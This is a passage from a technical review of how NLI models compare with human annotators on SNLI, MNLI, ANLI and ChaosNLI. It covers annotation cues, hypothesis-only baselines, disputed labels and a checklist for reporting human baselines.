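On SNLI, *When Informal Text Breaks NLI* (2026) reports 93.1% for a trained RoBERTa, 89.1% for a small trained ELECTRA and 87.9% for GPT-4o-mini, which was only prompted. Nangia and Bowman's panel has no score to compare with these because GLUE doesn't include SNLI. GPT-4o-mini is about four points above one new annotator. RoBERTa is four points above the 89.0% agreement figure but about two below the ceiling, which is probably near 95%. ELECTRA almost equals the agreement figure, which by 2018 practice its developers could have reported as matching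 human performance.

Human performance on ANLI is harder to estimate. In Williams, Thrush and Kiela's *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, one linguist reviewed all 3,200 development pairs and disagreed with the gold label on 3.3%, 2.5% and 2.2% of those in rounds 1, 2 and 3. That suggests a human score of about 97%. This is surely too high for someone new to the pairs, because the linguist could see the gold label while judging and validators had checked every pair before it entered the set.

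Some ANLI labels are also out of date. In one pair, the premise describes a 2004 remake of a 1978 film, and the hypothesis is that the film is both 41 and 15 years old. The gold label is entailment because the author wrote the pair in 2019. Anyone who calculates the ages from today's date will be marked wrong.

Grok 4.7 would still be 12 points behind a human score as low as 90%. Part of any such gap comes from how the writers chose the pairs. In the second and third rounds they had to fool RoBERTa, so its 56.1% is low partly by design, and nobody selected pairs to fool people. ANLI can show that a model still fails on pairs that people agree about, but not how far behind people the model is in general.

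### What a model learns from the corpus

Nobody validated MNLI's training pairs, so a model trained on them is learning to predict which kind of sentence the author had to write.

The author's label matches the gold label on 94.3% of the MNLI pairs that have a gold label. A system that always recovered the author's instructions would therefore beat the panel on both halves of MNLI and score about as high as the estimated ceiling, without having to judge any inference better than the panel did.

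The wording of the hypotheses can help a system predict the label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on hypotheses alone. It matched the gold label on 67.0% of SNLI's test pairs and on 53.9% and 52.3% of the pairs in the two halves of MNLI's test set. Always giving the most common label would score 34% or 35%.

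The cues come from shortcuts that workers took when writing three sentences for every premise. To contradict a premise, they used words such as "no", "never" and "nobody", or wrote that the person was sleeping, which rules out most other activities. To write a neutral sentence, they added an adjective or a reason. To write an entailment, they often replaced a specific word with a general one or removed words. In 8.8% of SNLI's entailed hypotheses, every word also appears in the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

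Annotators may have picked up some of these habits from SNLI's instructions. In the example about two dogs in a field, the entailed sentence mentions "animals outdoors" and the neutral one adds "to catch a stick." "Animal" and "outdoors" are among the words most typical of SNLI's entailments, and purpose clauses are typical of its neutral pairs.

Cues such as hypothesis length can decide a disputed pair. The hypothesis "A woman is listening to music" is short, and short hypotheses in SNLI are more likely than long ones to be labelled entailment. The gold label for that pair is entailment, although almost all of ChaosNLI's annotators chose neutral. A model that relied on length would therefore score higher on this pair than a careful reader.

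Gururangan and colleagues stress that cues don't make a label wrong. A dog is an animal, for example, and a model that labels that pair "entailment" may be drawing the inference, using the cue, or both. The score alone can't distinguish these cases, so a model that scores above the panel needs further tests.

### A test for cues

The simplest test splits the benchmark into easy pairs, which a hypothesis-only classifier gets right, and hard pairs, which it gets wrong. Gururangan and colleagues retrained Gong and colleagues' published model and found that it got 93.4% of the easy pairs and 72.7% of the hard pairs right on SNLI, and 87.6% and 64.1% on MNLI's matched half. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested OLMo 3 32B on the same kind of split and found a much smaller gap, with 93.6% on easy pairs and 87.4% on hard ones.

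A model can score lower on the hard pairs than on the easy ones without using cues. The hard pairs probably include more disputed pairs and more bad labels, which would lower anyone's score. Having a new panel label both halves can test this. If people's scores drop as much as the model's, the hard pairs are simply harder. If the model beats the panel only on the easy pairs, its lead comes from the cues.

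A stronger test uses new pairs written without the cues. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took sentences written on Wikipedia after 1 September 2026, so that no model could have seen them. Two other language models wrote hypotheses, some in MNLI's style and some under rules against the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. After volunteers checked the labels, 168 pairs in MNLI's style and 148 without the cues remained.

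All eight models scored higher on the MNLI-style pairs than on the cue-free ones, by 0.8 to 5.0 points. These differences are about as large as the gaps people argue over when they compare a model with a human panel. With so few pairs, any one difference could be due to chance, but all eight were in the same direction. The cue-free hypotheses were also longer, which could have contributed. The models' scores can't be compared with a human score, because the team kept a pair only if the volunteers' labels matched the intended one, so human accuracy on these pairs is 100% by construction.

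They also deleted words to see what the models relied on. With every noun gone, the models kept 50–75% of their above-chance score on the MNLI-style pairs and 37–57% on the others. With everything gone except nouns and verbs, which removes words like "not" and "never", the order reversed: they kept 42–59% on the MNLI-style pairs and 62–74% on the others. (Grok 4.7 didn't take this second test.)

On MNLI, the trained RoBERTa still got about 72% of the pairs right with all nouns removed, although human readers find many such pairs impossible to label. On ANLI, which has fewer cues, the RoBERTa trained for it fell to about 39%.

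These results don't mean that the models only use cues. On the intact cue-free pairs, all eight scored between 93% and 98%.

### A test for knowing the majority

A model can also outscore the panel for a better reason, which is that it has learned what most people would say. Its answers then avoid the sampling error of a five-person vote, and its score can rise towards the ceiling. Researchers can test for this by collecting many new labels for the same pairs and scoring the model again. Its score should improve against these more reliable labels if it has learned the majority view, but not if it has learned the quirks of the old labels.

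Nie and colleagues ran this test on models trained on SNLI and MNLI together, using ChaosNLI's disputed pairs. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) did the same for prompted models, the largest of which was Llama 3.1 405B.

| Score on disputed pairs | MNLI, original gold | MNLI, new majority | SNLI, original gold | SNLI, new majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second crowd of 100 people | 66% | 86% | 77.5% | 94% |
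| RoBERTa-large, trained | 67.4% | 63.5% | 74.9% | 78.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, prompted | 64.0% | 69.7% | 64.6% | 67.3% |

On MNLI, the trained RoBERTa matched the original labels as often as the majority vote of 100 people did. When the new labels replaced the old, the crowd gained 20 points and RoBERTa lost four. All nine models that Nie and colleagues tested lost between four and seven points on MNLI. Llama, which was not trained on the corpus, gained almost six. These results are good evidence that the trained models had learned something particular to MNLI's original labels.

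The cause could be the author's cues or the reading habits of the original workers, who came from a different platform. The test can't separate the two, but neither is better judgement. All nine trained models gained a little on SNLI, so they had learned more there of what people in general would say, though they were still far behind the second crowd.

### Where models go wrong

Models are most accurate on the pairs where annotators agree most. Nie and colleagues divided ChaosNLI's SNLI and MNLI pairs into equal-sized groups by how evenly the 100 annotators had split. Accuracy fell from about 90% in the group with the most agreement to about 50% in the group with the least, where most models stayed below 60%. Madaan and colleagues found the same decline for Llama 3.1 405B and a less regular one for the 8-billion-parameter version.

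They also read 40 of the larger model's MNLI predictions, focusing on its errors, and found some ambiguity in every one. In one pair, the speaker says you could annex Cuba but "they wouldn't like that a bit", and the hypothesis calls annexing Cuba a great idea. The gold label is contradiction. Llama answered neutral, as did 31 of 100 people.

In another pair, the premise is that someone thought working on Liddy's campaign would be better than working on Bob's, and the hypothesis is that they thought they would like Liddy's best. Llama chose entailment, as 66 people did, and was marked wrong because the gold label is neutral. The printed examples come from ChaosNLI, which contains only disputed pairs. If the rest of the 40 pairs also come from ChaosNLI, it is less surprising that all of them were found ambiguous.

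In *Overconfidence in the Face of Ambiguity with Adversarial Data*, Li and Michael (2022) scored models against one randomly chosen annotator and compared them with the best possible score, which comes from always giving the most common label. The gap between the two scores shows how much of the drop in accuracy is avoidable. The models came close to the best possible score on the clearest pairs and on the most evenly divided ones, and fell short in between. On an evenly divided pair, even a perfect reader matches only half of the annotators, so a model has little room to do worse.

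The same comparison is possible for a whole benchmark. RoBERTa-large mislabeled 521 of the 1,599 MNLI pairs on which exactly three original votes matched. If it scores 90.2% on the full matched development set, in line with RoBERTa's published result, it mislabels about 960 pairs in all. The right-hand column is for someone who always gives the majority label of a large crowd, and its second entry is the estimate from the 60/40 mixture.

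| MNLI matched development pairs | Pairs | RoBERTa's errors | Errors of the crowd's majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five original votes matched | 1,599 | 521 | 508 |
| Four or five matched | 8,216 | about 440 | about 120 |

More than half of RoBERTa's errors fall on a sixth of the pairs, which is why Nie and colleagues question whether further progress on these benchmarks is worth measuring. But a crowd of 100 people would make almost as many errors on those pairs. Nearly all the errors that RoBERTa could have avoided, roughly 320 of them, are on pairs where at least four of the five original voters agreed.

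### Do gains on disputed pairs mean anything?

On disputed pairs, accuracy against the original gold labels means very little. Someone who always gave the new crowd's majority label would score 68.2% on MNLI's disputed pairs and 75.0% on SNLI's, and RoBERTa-large already scored within a point of those figures. A later model could reach 80% on either set only by luck or by learning the labeling habits of a few hundred original annotators.

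Models can make real gains against new labels because they still have much room to improve. On MNLI's disputed pairs, RoBERTa was more than 20 points behind the second crowd. In *SHALA-LLM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on ChaosNLI in two ways. The model scored 60.3% with only a prompt, 69.9% after training that rewarded it for the majority label, and 76.8% after training that rewarded it for predicting how people's labels were split. The model learned from ChaosNLI's own labels, so some of the gain may be specific to that crowd.

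The first kind of training increased the distance between the model's predicted label shares and the human ones from 0.375 to 0.477, and the second kind reduced it to 0.181. A model can therefore become more accurate on disputed pairs while getting worse at showing that people dispute them.

Reasoning before answering has mixed effects on accuracy. Chen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, compared seven models' answers on ChaosNLI before and after reasoning. All seven became more accurate on SNLI, with final accuracies between 75% and 78%. Five became less accurate on MNLI, where final accuracies for all seven were between 61% and 69%. On each corpus, six of the seven models' predicted label distributions moved closer to the human distributions.

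A score of 75–78% would be level with the second crowd on the original SNLI labels, but at least 16 points behind on the new majority labels.

Madaan and colleagues ask whether a model should side with the majority when people disagree. For a benchmark with one correct answer per pair, it should, because no other answer scores better on average. But the benefit is small on close pairs. If people split 55 to 45, the five-vote gold label agrees with the majority only 59% of the time, so a model that always picked the majority label would score only nine points above a coin toss. The 55–45 split is more useful than either label to someone who wants to know what a sentence implies.

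### What to report

Published human scores often leave out what a reader needs for these comparisons. In the survey of image benchmarks by Kang and colleagues, only one of the reports with a human baseline stated a time limit for the people. A report that compares a model with people on inference should contain the following:

1. Which human quantity the score is: one person's accuracy, a panel's, the achievable ceiling or single-annotator agreement. If the human and model scores summarize their answers differently, *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks for a short justification. An example is a panel's vote beside one model answer.
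2. Who the people were, how many took part, how the team recruited and paid them, how much practice they had, and whether any of them had written or labelled the corpus.
3. How many people labelled each item, how the team broke ties, how many items there were and how the team chose them.
4. The margin of error on the human score and on the gap between people and model. Suppose each misses 40 of the same 500 pairs, and 26 of those pairs are the same. They differ on 28 pairs, so the margin on the gap is 2.1 points. Settling a gap of one point would take about 2,200 shared pairs.
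5. The model's score on exactly the items that people answered, against the same labels. MNLI's panel and T5 don't meet this condition, since the panel saw 500 pairs and T5 answered the full test set.
6. What the model had learned from: the corpus's training pairs, a few examples in the prompt or only an instruction, and whether it reasoned before answering.
7. Both scores split by agreement, at least into pairs with five, four and three matching votes, with the best possible score for each group where someone has collected enough labels to estimate it.
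8. The score of a classifier that sees only the hypothesis, and the model's and people's scores on the pairs it gets wrong. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also recommend testing on pairs written after the model's training data ends.
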